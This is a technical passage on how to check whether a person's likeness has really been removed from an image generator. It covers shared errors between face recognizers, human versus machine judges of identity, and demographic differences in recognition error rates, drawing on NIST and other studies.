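Recognizers trained on the same photographs probably share many mistakes. A collection of celebrity portraits has few sketches, oil paintings or half-distorted faces, so every network trained on it may do badly on these. Recognizers can also share errors that come from how the images are prepared. In *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, AdaFace used the same face detector and alignment as ArcFace, so if the software misplaced the eyes in a distorted face, both recognizers received the same badly aligned picture.

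The overall rate of agreement between two recognizers does not show whether they share errors, because most outputs of a well-edited model do not show the target. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images still show the removed person, and both recognizers miss all 20 and raise no false alarms. They agree on every image, and the removal wrongly appears complete.

Measuring shared errors requires images that do show the person, according to people who have looked at them. Suppose a team has 100 such images from an edited model and gets these results from recognizers A and B:

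| | B recognizes the person | B misses the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognizes the person | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A misses the person | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each recognizer has a sensitivity of 60%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the person in 40% × 40% = 16% of the images, so together they would catch 84%. In fact both miss 30%, and together they catch only 70%. Writing m for each recognizer's miss rate and ρ for the correlation between their misses:

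share missed by both = m(A) × m(B) + ρ × √[m(A) × (1 − m(A)) × m(B) × (1 − m(B))]

Here ρ is (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.58. The share of A's misses that B catches is simpler and may be more useful. B catches 10 of the 40 images that A misses, or 25%, compared with the 60% it would catch if their errors were independent.

If neither recognizer flags any of 500 independent outputs, the 95% upper limit on the combined recognition rate is 0.6%. If the recognizers' errors were independent, the upper limit on the true presence rate would be 0.6% / 0.84, or about 0.7%. With the measured overlap, it is 0.6% / 0.70, or about 0.9%. Recognizer A alone would have given 1.0%, so adding B lowered the limit only slightly.

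The measurement needs a fair number of labels, because even with 10 catches among 40 misses, the 95% interval for the share of A's misses that B catches runs from about 13% to 41%. The team should also check whether the shared misses are concentrated in a few people. If they are, the pair may work well for most people and fail completely for some. Shared false alarms need a separate table, built from images that do not show the person.

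A successful edit leaves few likenesses to label, but a team could produce more by running the same method at a weaker setting. Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that with η = 0, PIU's faces moved toward the anchor but kept recognizable traits of the original person, which makes them the kind of partly removed likeness such a test needs. Likenesses that remain after the full edit may be harder to recognize, so both recognizers could miss a larger share of them than they miss in the test.

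## Where people and machines recognize different things

Every check on a recognizer so far has relied on people to judge which images show the target. That makes sense if people and the recognizer look for the same thing and people are better at finding it. Neither condition always holds for faces. Good recognizers match photographs of strangers more accurately than most people do, and an altered face can mislead recognizers but not people, or the reverse.

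### The gain from averaging a person with a machine

In 2018, a team led by P. Jonathon Phillips of the US standards agency NIST compared people with four neural-network face recognizers. The test had 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. The 184 participants rated each pair from −3 (confident they were different people) to +3 (confident they were the same person). They included 57 forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for courts, 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons such as visa checks, and 13 super-recognizers, who have exceptional natural ability. The others were 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students.

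The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a judge gives a random same-person pair a higher score than a random different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Unlocking the power of partnership* and report a median AUC of 0.815 for the participants and an AUC of 0.958 for A2017b, the best of the four recognizers. The test allows 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair, so A2017b got 92 of them right.

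David White, a member of the 2018 team, reports in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that students averaged more than 30% errors, while examiners and reviewers averaged less than 10%. But every group included people who scored close to chance and people with perfect scores. Slides from NIST report no statistical difference among examiners, reviewers and super-recognizers.

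White also reports that averaging one examiner's ratings with the best recognizer's gave perfect accuracy on this test. To average the two, Phillips and colleagues first convert the recognizer's similarity s to the human scale:

converted similarity = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s_min and s_max are the recognizer's lowest and highest similarities in the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. A similarity halfway between the recognizer's extremes becomes 0 on the scale from −3 to +3. If the recognizer's converted score is +1 and the person's rating is −2, the average is −0.5.

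Averaging does not always help. When Phillips and colleagues paired each of the 184 participants with A2017b, the median AUC rose to 0.969. The mean was only 0.944, below the recognizer's own 0.958, because weak partners sharply lowered some results. The mean rose to 0.975 when the team averaged only for people whose own AUC was within 0.188 of the recognizer's, and used the recognizer alone for everyone else. A person with an AUC of 0.77 could therefore still improve on the recognizer's result. In another test, with 84 pairs and a different recognizer, the useful margin was only 0.092.

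The team chose the margins that worked best on the same data, so they may be too generous for a new test. The two recognizers also date from 2015 and 2017, and people would probably add less to a stronger recognizer.

### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

A less accurate partner can help only if it makes different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 20 hard face pairs from an international proficiency test for forensic laboratories. Examiners averaged an AUC of 91.0%, super-recognizers 88.0%, ten open-source recognizers (including ArcFace) 87.6% and novices 76.2%. The team then checked whether people and recognizers ranked the pairs by similarity in the same order.

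For photographs of the same person, people and the machine recognizers agreed weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.27. For photographs of different people the correlation was −0.19, so pairs that the recognizers scored as more alike tended to look less alike to people. Super-recognizers and examiners agreed with each other on these pairs, with a correlation of 0.37.

The negative correlation rests on only seven pairs of different people, and adding raters would not increase the number of pairs. Other studies found more agreement. In Parde (2022), *Twin identification over viewpoint change*, 87 people and a neural network compared faces, including those of identical twins. The people's similarity ratings correlated significantly with the network's in six of nine types of pair, at 0.38 to 0.63. Even at 0.63, one set of ratings leaves about 60% of the variation in the other unexplained.

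Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial face recognizers in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*. Pairs of photographs that were hard for people tended to be hard for the recognizers too. But when the team altered one photograph so that the person appeared to be of another sex or race, the recognizers matched pairs that people would not. The recognizers that did best on the ordinary tests accepted the most altered pairs, so poor quality does not explain their disagreement with people.

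People probably help most with a recognizer's misses. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* argues that a recognizer may miss a match because of a face mask, makeup or an injury, which a person can easily see. When it wrongly matches two strangers, they usually look alike and may fool a person too. The paper calls for experiments that test the two kinds of error separately. If this is right, it is another reason to have people check the images the recognizer did not flag.

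### Altered faces that mislead only one of them

The clearest evidence that people and recognizers differ comes from the de-identification study by Wei and colleagues, who showed people some of the altered photographs they had tested on recognizers. After the team excluded two of the 24 participants for failing quality checks, the remaining 22 completed 1,386 trials with photographs of 30 people. In 858 trials, they rated single images for naturalness and visible defects. In the other 528, they saw an original photograph beside its altered copy and answered "same person", "different people" or "unsure". This gave 44 identity judgments for each of the 12 de-identification methods.

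The table compares these answers with the share of faces that the three recognizers together still matched, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Method | How it alters the face | Recognizers still matched | People said "same person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Adds noise | 92.1% | 100% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds noise | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| Chameleon | Adds noise | 73.0% | 93.2% |
| TIP-IM | Adds noise | 7.0% | 90.9% |
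| TI-DIM | Adds noise | 6.5% | 88.6% |
| Adv-Makeup | Repaints | 100% | 97.7% |
| DeID-rPPG | Repaints | 100% | 97.7% |
| WeakenDiff | Repaints | 99.9% | 79.5% |
| AMT-GAN | Repaints | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| DiffAM | Repaints | 99.6% | 63.6% |
| G²Face | Repaints | 99.0% | 61.4% |
| CIAGAN | Repaints | 4.1% | 11.4% |

TIP-IM fooled the recognizers on 93% of faces, but people still saw the same person in 91% of pairs. DiffAM fooled the recognizers on only 0.4% of faces, yet people saw the same person in 64% of pairs. Only CIAGAN, which replaces the whole face, usually fooled both the recognizers and people.

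If people and recognizers agreed perfectly about which methods hide a face best, the rank correlation between the recognizers' failures and people's "same person" answers would be −1. Across all 12 methods it was −0.247, and without CIAGAN it would be about −0.02. But it was −1.000 both among the five methods that add noise and among the seven that repaint the face. Wei and colleagues conclude that their machine score ranks methods correctly within a family but not across families.

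The perfect correlations look stronger than they are. PGD and MI-FGSM differ by 0.1 percentage points for the recognizers and by one judgment out of 44 for people. Six of the seven repainting methods hid at most 1% of faces from the recognizers, although people's "same person" rates for those six ranged from 61% to 98%. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.94 for the repainting methods. The team's advance plan also describes a comparison across methods but not the split into families.

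The human rates are uncertain too. The raters were a convenience sample, and the 95% intervals run from 80% to 100% for TIP-IM and from 45% to 80% for DiffAM. Both pictures in a pair came from the same photograph, so raters could match the hair, clothes, pose or background instead of the face. They also knew that one picture had been altered. No pair showed two different people, so the study did not measure how often these raters would mistake two strangers for the same person.

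These weaknesses probably inflate the 91% for TIP-IM. They cannot easily explain the 64% for DiffAM, since matching backgrounds should have raised that figure. Some raters may have answered "unsure" because DiffAM's pictures, which got the lowest naturalness ratings, looked damaged. But raters found TI-DIM's pictures almost as unnatural and still saw the same person in 89% of pairs. The evidence that people and recognizers respond to different changes is therefore fairly good, although the exact percentages may not hold for other photographs.

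People and machines agree more when an alteration simply destroys information. Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception*, tested eight ways of masking drivers' faces in video, such as reducing the face to its edges or covering it with an avatar. They had 160 students study about 20 faces, each for 16 seconds in total, and then pick out those people in five-second videos. The team measured success by d′:

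d′ = z(share of studied faces recognized) − z(share of new faces wrongly recognized)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means guessing. The students scored 1.11 on unmasked videos and between 0.16 and 0.59 on masked ones. For a viewer with no bias toward either answer, these scores correspond to 71% correct on unmasked videos and 53% to 62% on masked ones. A neural network performed comparably on the masked videos. None of the masks was designed to exploit a recognizer's particular weaknesses, as TIP-IM's noise is.

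### People as judges of removal

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, report one of the few tests of removal itself that used human judges. Their method applies to portrait generators that use a person's photograph and a text prompt to draw that person in a new scene. It retrains only the encoder that turns the photograph into numbers, and changes mainly the numbers that vary most when software swaps one face for another.

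The team asked 54 participants whether pairs of pictures, one from before the edit and one from after, showed the same person. There were 12 pairs. It compared IREU with an earlier method, BIA, and with a simple baseline that pushes the whole encoding away from the original. The similarities below come from CurricularFace and also compare pictures from before and after the edit:

| People removed | Method | Similarity | Judged the same person |
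|---|---|---|---|
| One | BIA | 0.30 | 27.92% |
| One | Baseline | 0.03 | 8.33% |
| One | IREU | 0.21 | 6.95% |
| Five | BIA | 0.43 | 59.03% |
| Five | Baseline | 0.13 | 11.81% |
| Five | IREU | 0.23 | 12.50% |

People and the recognizer broadly agree here, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the six rows, but human judgments did not change in proportion to similarity. With one person removed, people judged the baseline and IREU almost the same, although their similarities were 0.03 and 0.21. Similarity rose less from IREU to BIA, which scored 0.30, yet four times as large a share of people saw the same person. A paper that reports only average similarity could therefore exaggerate a difference that nobody sees or understate one that many people would notice.

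The choice of comparison picture also mattered. CurricularFace gave BIA's output a similarity of only 0.05 to the photograph the user supplied, and IREU's output 0.01. By these scores, both edits look nearly complete, but participants still saw the same person in 28% of BIA's pairs.

With so few pairs, one unusual face could shift the results noticeably. The number of judgments is also unclear. If all 54 participants had judged 12 pairs for each method, each row would have 648 judgments, but no whole number out of 648 gives 59.03%. The team reports human judgments only for the removed people, so IREU's 7% can't be compared with a rate for unedited pictures or for pairs of strangers.

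### How the answer depends on the viewer

White notes that most people are extremely accurate at recognizing faces they know well but much worse with strangers. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, put the average person's error rate for unfamiliar faces at 10% to 30%, depending on the test. People do even worse when picking a stranger out of a list of candidates, as police do after a database search. White reports that the average person made an error in half of these decisions.

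A test with strangers may therefore miss likenesses that a sister or a colleague would see at once. IREU's participants compared two pictures, which requires no knowledge of the person. The students who studied the drivers' faces had some familiarity with them, but 16 seconds with a studio portrait gives much less familiarity than years of acquaintance. Neither result shows how well relatives would recognize a half-removed face.

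Experts differ from ordinary viewers and from one another. In the study by Towler and colleagues, super-recognizers leaned toward answering "same person", and nearly a third of their errors were highly confident matches of two different people. Forensic examiners made no errors of that kind and answered "inconclusive" in 9.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% for super-recognizers. A lab that used only super-recognizers might find more remaining likenesses but also more false ones.

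Examiners' caution takes time. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, about 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognizers spent 1.1 hours. At those speeds, one examiner would need about 540 hours to check the 1,250 images in a typical celebrity test, and one super-recognizer about 70. Towler and colleagues suggest that police let super-recognizers screen the results of database searches and pass suspected matches to examiners. This division of labour would also suit a removal test, where missing a likeness is worse than reporting a false one.

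What viewers know beforehand also changes their answers. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* describes an experiment in which labels such as "same" or "different" next to a pair of faces changed people's accuracy. It also notes that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have little experience with. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people tended to follow a recognizer's decision even when it was wrong.

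These experiments did not use names, but a name could easily have a similar effect. A rater who knows that the prompt said "Taylor Swift" may see her in any blonde singer. Raters who see that the recognizer found nobody may stop looking. If human verdicts are meant to check the recognizer, raters should see neither the prompt nor the recognizer's output.

### Choosing the reference by the threat

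In the 2018 test, every pair had a correct answer, because somebody had posed for each photograph. Nobody posed for a generated face, so there is no record of who it "really" shows. Whether it shows the removed person depends on who could recognize that person in it. The true presence rate can therefore differ between kinds of viewer, and the harm that the edit is supposed to prevent decides which rate matters:

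| Who might recognize the person | Suitable judges | What they should see |
|---|---|---|
| A face-search engine | Several current recognizers | The output and the person's public photographs |
| A stranger with a photograph | People who do not know the person | The output beside a different photograph, mixed with pairs of lookalikes |
| A relative, colleague or fan | People who know the person | The output alone, mixed with pictures of other people |
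| A reader of a captioned fake | People who see the name | The output and its caption, mixed with captioned pictures of lookalikes |

Human judgment is the wrong reference when the concern is that a search engine could identify the removed person. Suppose a recognizer matches a generated face to that person, but everyone who looks at the picture says it is somebody else. By human judgment the match is a false alarm, yet a search engine that uses a similar recognizer may still return the person's name, which the edit was meant to prevent. The test should also look at more than the top match because, as White explains, such software gives its users a list of candidates to review.

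When the concern is recognition by relatives and colleagues, the recognizer is at most a convenient substitute for their judgment. An edit with an effect like TIP-IM's would hide the person from the search engine, but almost everyone who knows them would still recognize them. Recognizers usually work on a tightly aligned face, while people who know someone may also go by hair, build, clothes or a tattoo. A removal method that replaces a politician with a similar-looking politician in the same setting could therefore pass a face test and still embarrass the original politician.

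It is usually best to hide the name from raters because it biases them. For captioned deepfakes, though, showing raters the caption gives a more realistic result, because the deepfake's audience sees it too. The lookalikes are essential here because they show how much of the recognition comes from the caption. If viewers accept a stranger captioned with the name as often as they accept the model's output, removing the likeness from the model can't reduce that rate any further.

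Viewers who know the face are easy to find for celebrities but hard to find for private individuals, who may not want their relatives to inspect fake pictures of them. A developer might have to rely on a few volunteers or on the person pictured. The resulting rate would be imprecise, but these few viewers could still find failures that hundreds of strangers would overlook.

Developers who choose the reference based on the threat may pick whichever threat their model handles best. They can reduce that risk by naming the threat before they see any results. Someone who asks for removal probably doesn't want search engines or colleagues to recognize them, so an edit that passes only one of those tests has not met the request.

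### The noise in human judgment

People make many errors with strangers, differ widely in ability and follow misleading labels, so one could object that they are too unreliable to be a reference. A recognizer always gives the same picture the same score, but that doesn't make the score accurate. ArcFace and AdaFace are both this consistent, yet one matched more than three times as many of TIP-IM's faces as the other.

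Human error matters a great deal when the true presence rate is low. If raters mistake 5% of strangers for the removed person, a perfect removal will appear to leave a 5% presence rate. Suppose IREU's participants made that many false matches and caught 80% of real likenesses. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then reduce its 6.95% presence rate to (0.0695 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2.6%. With 10% false matches, the estimate would be negative. Human tests therefore need control pairs of different people. The tests of IREU and TIP-IM lacked them, which makes their results harder to interpret.

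Using several raters per image reduces random error. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. The gain will be smaller with real raters, who share some errors because a close lookalike can fool all of them. Still, in the study by Towler and colleagues, forensic laboratories that decided in groups of two to seven scored 97.4%, compared with 91.0% for individual examiners. Choosing raters by skill can also help. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the 2018 data and found that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognizers did.

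However, viewers can disagree without any of them being wrong. If three of ten colleagues recognize someone in a generated picture, a majority vote records the person as absent, but being recognized by three colleagues may be bad enough for that person. When the threat is recognition by people, the test should report the share of viewers who recognize the person in each picture, and keep the majority vote for questions with a single correct answer.

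## How recognition errors differ between demographic groups

A recognizer's sensitivity and specificity are averages over the pictures used to measure them. Both can vary with sex, age and ethnic origin, so the same edit can appear to work better for one group than another.

### One threshold, two groups

The recognizer may give lower similarity scores to two pictures of the same person in some demographic groups than in others. More of the remaining likenesses then fall below the threshold, so the removal looks better than it is. The recognizer may also give higher scores to pictures of different people in other groups, which makes the removal look worse than it is because more harmless substitutes are mistaken for the removed person.

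Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edited model draws 1,000 pictures for prompts that name people from group A and 1,000 for prompts that name people from group B. In each set, 100 pictures show the removed person and 900 show a substitute, so the true presence rate is 10% in both. The recognizer applies one threshold throughout. The table compares group A with three versions of group B:

| Group | Likenesses recognized, of 100 | Substitutes taken for the person, of 900 | Recognition rate |
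|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | 9.9% |
| B, if likenesses score lower | 60 | 9 | 6.9% |
| B, if different people look more alike | 90 | 36 | 12.6% |
| B, if both are true | 60 | 36 | 9.6% |

Group B's recognition rate can be almost the same as group A's even if the recognizer misses four times as many likenesses in group B and raises four times as many false alarms. Similar recognition rates are therefore poor evidence that a recognizer works equally well for both groups. Correcting the rates would require a separate sensitivity and specificity for each group.

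Sometimes one group has more false matches but fewer misses than another, or the reverse, because its scores are all shifted up or down. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a study of four recognizers on US police photographs that found more false matches but fewer misses for African Americans than for white people. Using a different threshold for each group would reduce such a gap. Most face recognition systems use a single threshold because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out, they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph.

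In a removal test, the tester knows whose face the edit was meant to remove, so they could set the recognizer's match threshold using pairs of different people who share that person's sex, age group and ethnic origin. This would equalize false match rates between groups, but the recognizer could still miss a larger share of likenesses in some groups than in others.

### False matches

The 2019 report by Grother and colleagues is NIST's largest published study of these differences. It covers 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police records. Only the police records listed race, so for the other photographs the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

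False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. On the application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. They were two to five times as high for women as for men and higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged. On the police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates.

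The effect of these differences on a removal test depends on the recognizer's threshold. NIST's current results page, *FRTE Demographics*, sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people match overall. At that threshold, even a group with 100 times the overall rate would add only about 0.3 percentage points of false alarms to a removal score. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* used a threshold that allowed 1% false matches. There, a group with ten times the overall rate would add about 10 points, enough to make a perfect removal look like a partial failure. NIST's ratios between groups may not apply at this looser threshold, because the ratios may change with the threshold.

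The choice of pairs used to set the threshold also matters. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs. A threshold that falsely matches 1 in 10,000 random pairs might therefore falsely match 1 in 100 of these similar pairs. Removal tests mostly involve similar pairs, because a good edit replaces the person with somebody of similar age, sex and appearance. A tester who sets the threshold on random pairs should therefore expect more false alarms than the stated rate.

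### Missed matches and photo quality

Differences in miss rates were much smaller, usually below a factor of three, and varied more between algorithms. Overall miss rates ranged from under 0.5% to over 10%, and the more accurate algorithms necessarily had smaller gaps. For a good recognizer, such a gap hardly affects a removal score. If it misses 1% of likenesses in one group and 3% in another, and a person from each group appears in 10% of outputs, their recognition rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

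Those rates describe ordinary photographs, though, and the gap between groups could be quite different for half-removed faces.

Photo quality explains much of the variation in misses. NIST's examples are dark-skinned people photographed in too little light, fair-skinned people photographed in too much, and very tall or short people photographed without anyone adjusting the camera. The 2019 results fit this explanation. Black people had the lowest miss rates on police photographs, which follow a standard set-up designed to work for all races. People born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest miss rates on border photographs, which were of lower quality. Misses were so rare in comparisons between good application photographs that differences between groups were hard to measure.

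Quality is probably not the only cause. Grother and colleagues caution that the differences on police photographs could partly reflect the time between two pictures of the same person, since ageing strongly affects misses.

Gaps in false match rates between demographic groups persist even in excellent photographs. NIST attributes them mainly to similar facial anatomy and says that having too few training photographs of a group can contribute. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, but the 2019 study did not test for causes.

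Generated images could bring back the quality problem. If an image generator draws dark-skinned faces with too little contrast, or an edit blurs some groups' faces more than others', the recognizer will probably miss more likenesses in those groups. A traveller whom a border system fails to recognize can try again, but a removal test counts a miss as a success, and nobody objects.

### Differences between recognizers

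The size of the gaps depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST's slides, updated in December 2025, give examples from one-to-many searches, in which software searches a large gallery for a face. In one example, searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the East European rate. For an algorithm with smaller gaps, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

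NIST warns that the make-up of the gallery also affects these figures. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within a group and remain fairly rare, group size explains a factor of about 3.4 in the 200-fold difference between East Asian and East European women, leaving a gap of roughly 60 times per comparison. The same adjustment raises the gap for West African women from 19 times to about 50. The software may therefore be about as likely to confuse two West African women as two East Asian women, even though the gaps in the search results are very different.

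Some algorithms in the 2019 study, including ones from Idemia, NEC and Toshiba, had no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups. NIST notes that the one-to-many algorithms with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate, so a developer doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for fairness. But these algorithms can adjust their scores using the gallery of faces they search, and a removal test that compares a face with one person's photographs has no such gallery.

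To compare algorithms, NIST also needed a way to combine many group error rates into one number. *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022) presents such measures as a target for developers, and two of them are now part of an international standard. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is lower when error rates are more even across groups. The other divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the nth root of the product of n rates).

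The choice of summary can change the impression considerably. Take three groups with invented false match rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst rate / best rate | 100 |
| Worst rate / geometric mean | 10 |
| Worst rate / arithmetic mean | 2.7 |

NIST's current table of one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025, reports all of these measures. It lists false match rates for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, covering two sexes, five age groups and five regions. For misses, it lists the best and worst results by region of birth when airport photographs are compared with good portraits. Removal tests need to separate the two errors because they shift the score in opposite directions.

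Even a complete set of NIST results would not be enough to determine how the celebrity classifier GCD's error rates differ between demographic groups. The algorithms NIST tests can compare any two faces, including those of people absent from their training data. GCD can only choose from a fixed list of names, so its errors also depend on who is on that list.

### Faces altered to hide identity

*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) found that the groups recognizers handle badly are not always the easiest to hide from them. The paper reports more than 500 experiments on seven methods of obscuring faces in photographs, from simple pixelation to generators that create a new face. One of its four test collections had 100 people and 2,500 pictures for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

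Bias was usually high for Black men, both in ordinary face recognition and when faces were obscured. The researchers attribute this to how much the obscuring methods changed these men's pictures. Differences between groups depended more on the obscuring method and the recognizer than on the image collection, but the collection with lower-quality pictures sometimes gave results inconsistent with the others. A capability-removal test that measures group differences on a single set of poor photographs could be unreliable for the same reason.

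Several methods also failed to process many pictures, especially of Asian women and Black men, because the software found no face to alter. In a removal test, such failures can be mistaken for successful removals. Suppose a detector finds a face in 95% of one group's images and 80% of another's, and the recognizer identifies the removed person in 10% of the detected faces in both groups. If images without a detected face count as "not recognized", the recognition rates are 9.5% and 8%, and the edit seems to work better for the group with more detection failures.

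Wei and colleagues compared 12 de-identification methods and reached the more reassuring conclusion that the methods lack the group-specific failures known from face recognition. No method's overall score differed by more than 0.035 between women and men or by more than 0.064 across seven ethnic groups, where PGD had the widest range.

But the overall score is the harmonic mean of five parts, and only one measures how well the method hides identity. The others cover image quality and how well the altered face preserves age, expression, gaze, pulse signals and other features. Better preservation can therefore offset worse privacy in one group. The privacy part is also only an average similarity, with no threshold.

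In the published results, TIP-IM had the best overall score, 0.607, which differed by only 0.014 across ethnic groups. Even a gap that small is compatible with one group being recognized twice as often as another. Suppose one group scored 0.607 and another 0.593, and the whole difference came from privacy. Under the scoring formula, the second group's average similarity to the original faces would be about 0.09 higher. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the recognizers still matched 7.0% of TIP-IM's faces overall. If every similarity rose by 0.09, they would match more than 14%.

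That calculation shows what difference the score could hide, and the actual difference may be much smaller. One result for Chameleon hints at a larger difference. When Wei and colleagues gave privacy half the weight instead of a fifth, Chameleon's range across ethnic groups grew from 0.050 to 0.075 while its overall score fell from 0.508 to 0.357, so the range rose from about a tenth of the score to about a fifth.

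The study does not report false match or miss rates by group. Its thresholds come from pairs drawn from the whole collection, which the team balanced across 14 combinations of sex and ethnic group. If the groups are equal in size, about one random pair in 14 comes from the same group. If nearly all false matches occur in those pairs, a stated rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes an average of about 14 in 1,000 within groups, and could be much higher in some groups than in others.

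### Generated faces

Generated faces are closer than photographs to the material of a removal test, and they let researchers vary one feature at a time. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used the generator EG3D to make 100 random faces, then turned each into male and female versions of a Black, a white and an East Asian face. They then changed the pose, lighting, age or expression of every version. This gave 10,200 images and 48,000 pairs, most of which showed different faces of the same race and sex.

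The team used the judgments of nine people as the reference. Each person rated every pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different", and the team compared these ratings with the results of three recognizers. Two were ArcFace networks trained on Glint360K and MS1MV3, datasets on which recognizers in the study by Wei and colleagues were also trained. All three were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

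Human ratings showed no statistical difference between the groups in how similar or different the paired faces looked. This is evidence against the explanation that EG3D generates less varied Black and East Asian faces, which anyone would find harder to tell apart. The recognizers therefore seem to be responsible for at least part of the gap, which is good reason to expect group differences when the same kinds of recognizer judge edited generators. The size of the gap could differ, since none of the faces came from a model that had a capability removed.

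### Group results in removal tests

It is unclear whether any removal paper reports recognition rates by demographic group. These papers usually report averages over all removed people or rates for single celebrities, and neither shows how well the edit works for a particular group.

Papers that report a rate for each person could easily add group averages, but the usual tests are too small for firm conclusions. Dividing 50 removed celebrities into eight groups leaves about six people in each. If the edit either works completely or fails completely for each person, six successes out of six are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that group.

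Choosing people whom GCD already recognizes well can also hide the problem. If GCD is less accurate for some group, fewer members of that group qualify, and those who do are the ones it recognizes best. The test may then show equal results for all groups because it excludes the people whose results would differ.

The number of people from a group on GCD's list also affects the score. Suppose GCD, which always returns a name, gives each substitute face the name of a random person from the same group. The removed person's name would come up in 0.5% of cases if the list has 200 people from that group, but in 10% if it has ten. Removal will therefore tend to look worse for people from groups with few names on the list. It will tend to look better for people from groups with many names, because GCD has more similar faces to confuse with a remaining likeness and is more likely to give it the wrong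 name. A breakdown of the list by sex, age and ethnic origin would show how serious this is.

The large collections of face photographs used to train recognizers also represent demographic groups unevenly. After Wei and colleagues merged and filtered four such collections, software classified 69.5% of the faces as white and 1.3% as Southeast Asian, and 66.4% as male. Filtering may have changed these proportions, and the software makes mistakes, but these effects are too small to explain the whole imbalance. People from poorly represented groups may be less likely to be on a celebrity list, and a recognizer that compares faces may also have learned less about people who look like them.

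### The other-race effect in human judges

Group differences in accuracy remain when a human panel replaces the recognizer. People are less accurate with faces from unfamiliar ethnic groups, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy depends on the combination of their own demographics and those of the people in the photographs. The same panel can therefore be a fairly good reference for one person removed from the model and a poor reference for another.

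Suppose a panel mistakes 5% of strangers for the removed person when the faces come from a familiar group, and 15% when they come from an unfamiliar one. If one person from each group were perfectly removed, the panel would still report presence rates of 5% and 15%. Checked against these verdicts, a recognizer that correctly flagged nobody would appear to have missed many more likenesses in the unfamiliar group.

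A panel of human raters and a recognizer may also share a bias if both learned mostly from white faces. Their agreement would then be least informative for the people both judge badly, so it is hard to use one to check the other without knowing who the raters are.

Wei and colleagues balanced the faces in their human test by sex and ethnic group, but they did not balance the 22 raters. There were also too few raters to show whether accuracy depended on the rater and the face belonging to the same group. Liang and colleagues had 1,905 people rate their pairs and found no difference between groups. This result is encouraging for large panels, but an average over many raters can hide opposite errors by raters from different backgrounds.

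A removal test can reduce the problem by including raters familiar with the removed person's ethnic group. It also needs control pairs that each show two different people from that group, because how often raters falsely match white faces would be a poor guide to how often they confuse two East Asian women.

### Measuring group differences with few hand labels

Measuring a recognizer's errors for each group normally takes a large collection of correctly labelled photographs. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, avoid most of this work by estimating the labels from the recognizers' own scores. A tester supplies names, along with each person's sex and ethnic group, and the method proceeds as follows:

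1. It searches the web for recent pictures of each person, which the recognizers are unlikely to have seen in training. Between 20% and 80% of the faces found typically belong to the right person.
2. Several recognizers score every pair of faces found under the same name. Pictures of one person form a block of high scores, even if a few individual pairs score low.
3. For each recognizer, a standard calculation on the table of scores (finding its leading eigenvector) picks out the largest block. The method assumes that this block shows the right person.
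4. The recognizers vote on each picture, and the majority decides its label. If a name yields more than one prominent person, the method discards it.
5. The method uses these labels to estimate each recognizer's misses and false matches. For false matches, it compares people from the same demographic group.

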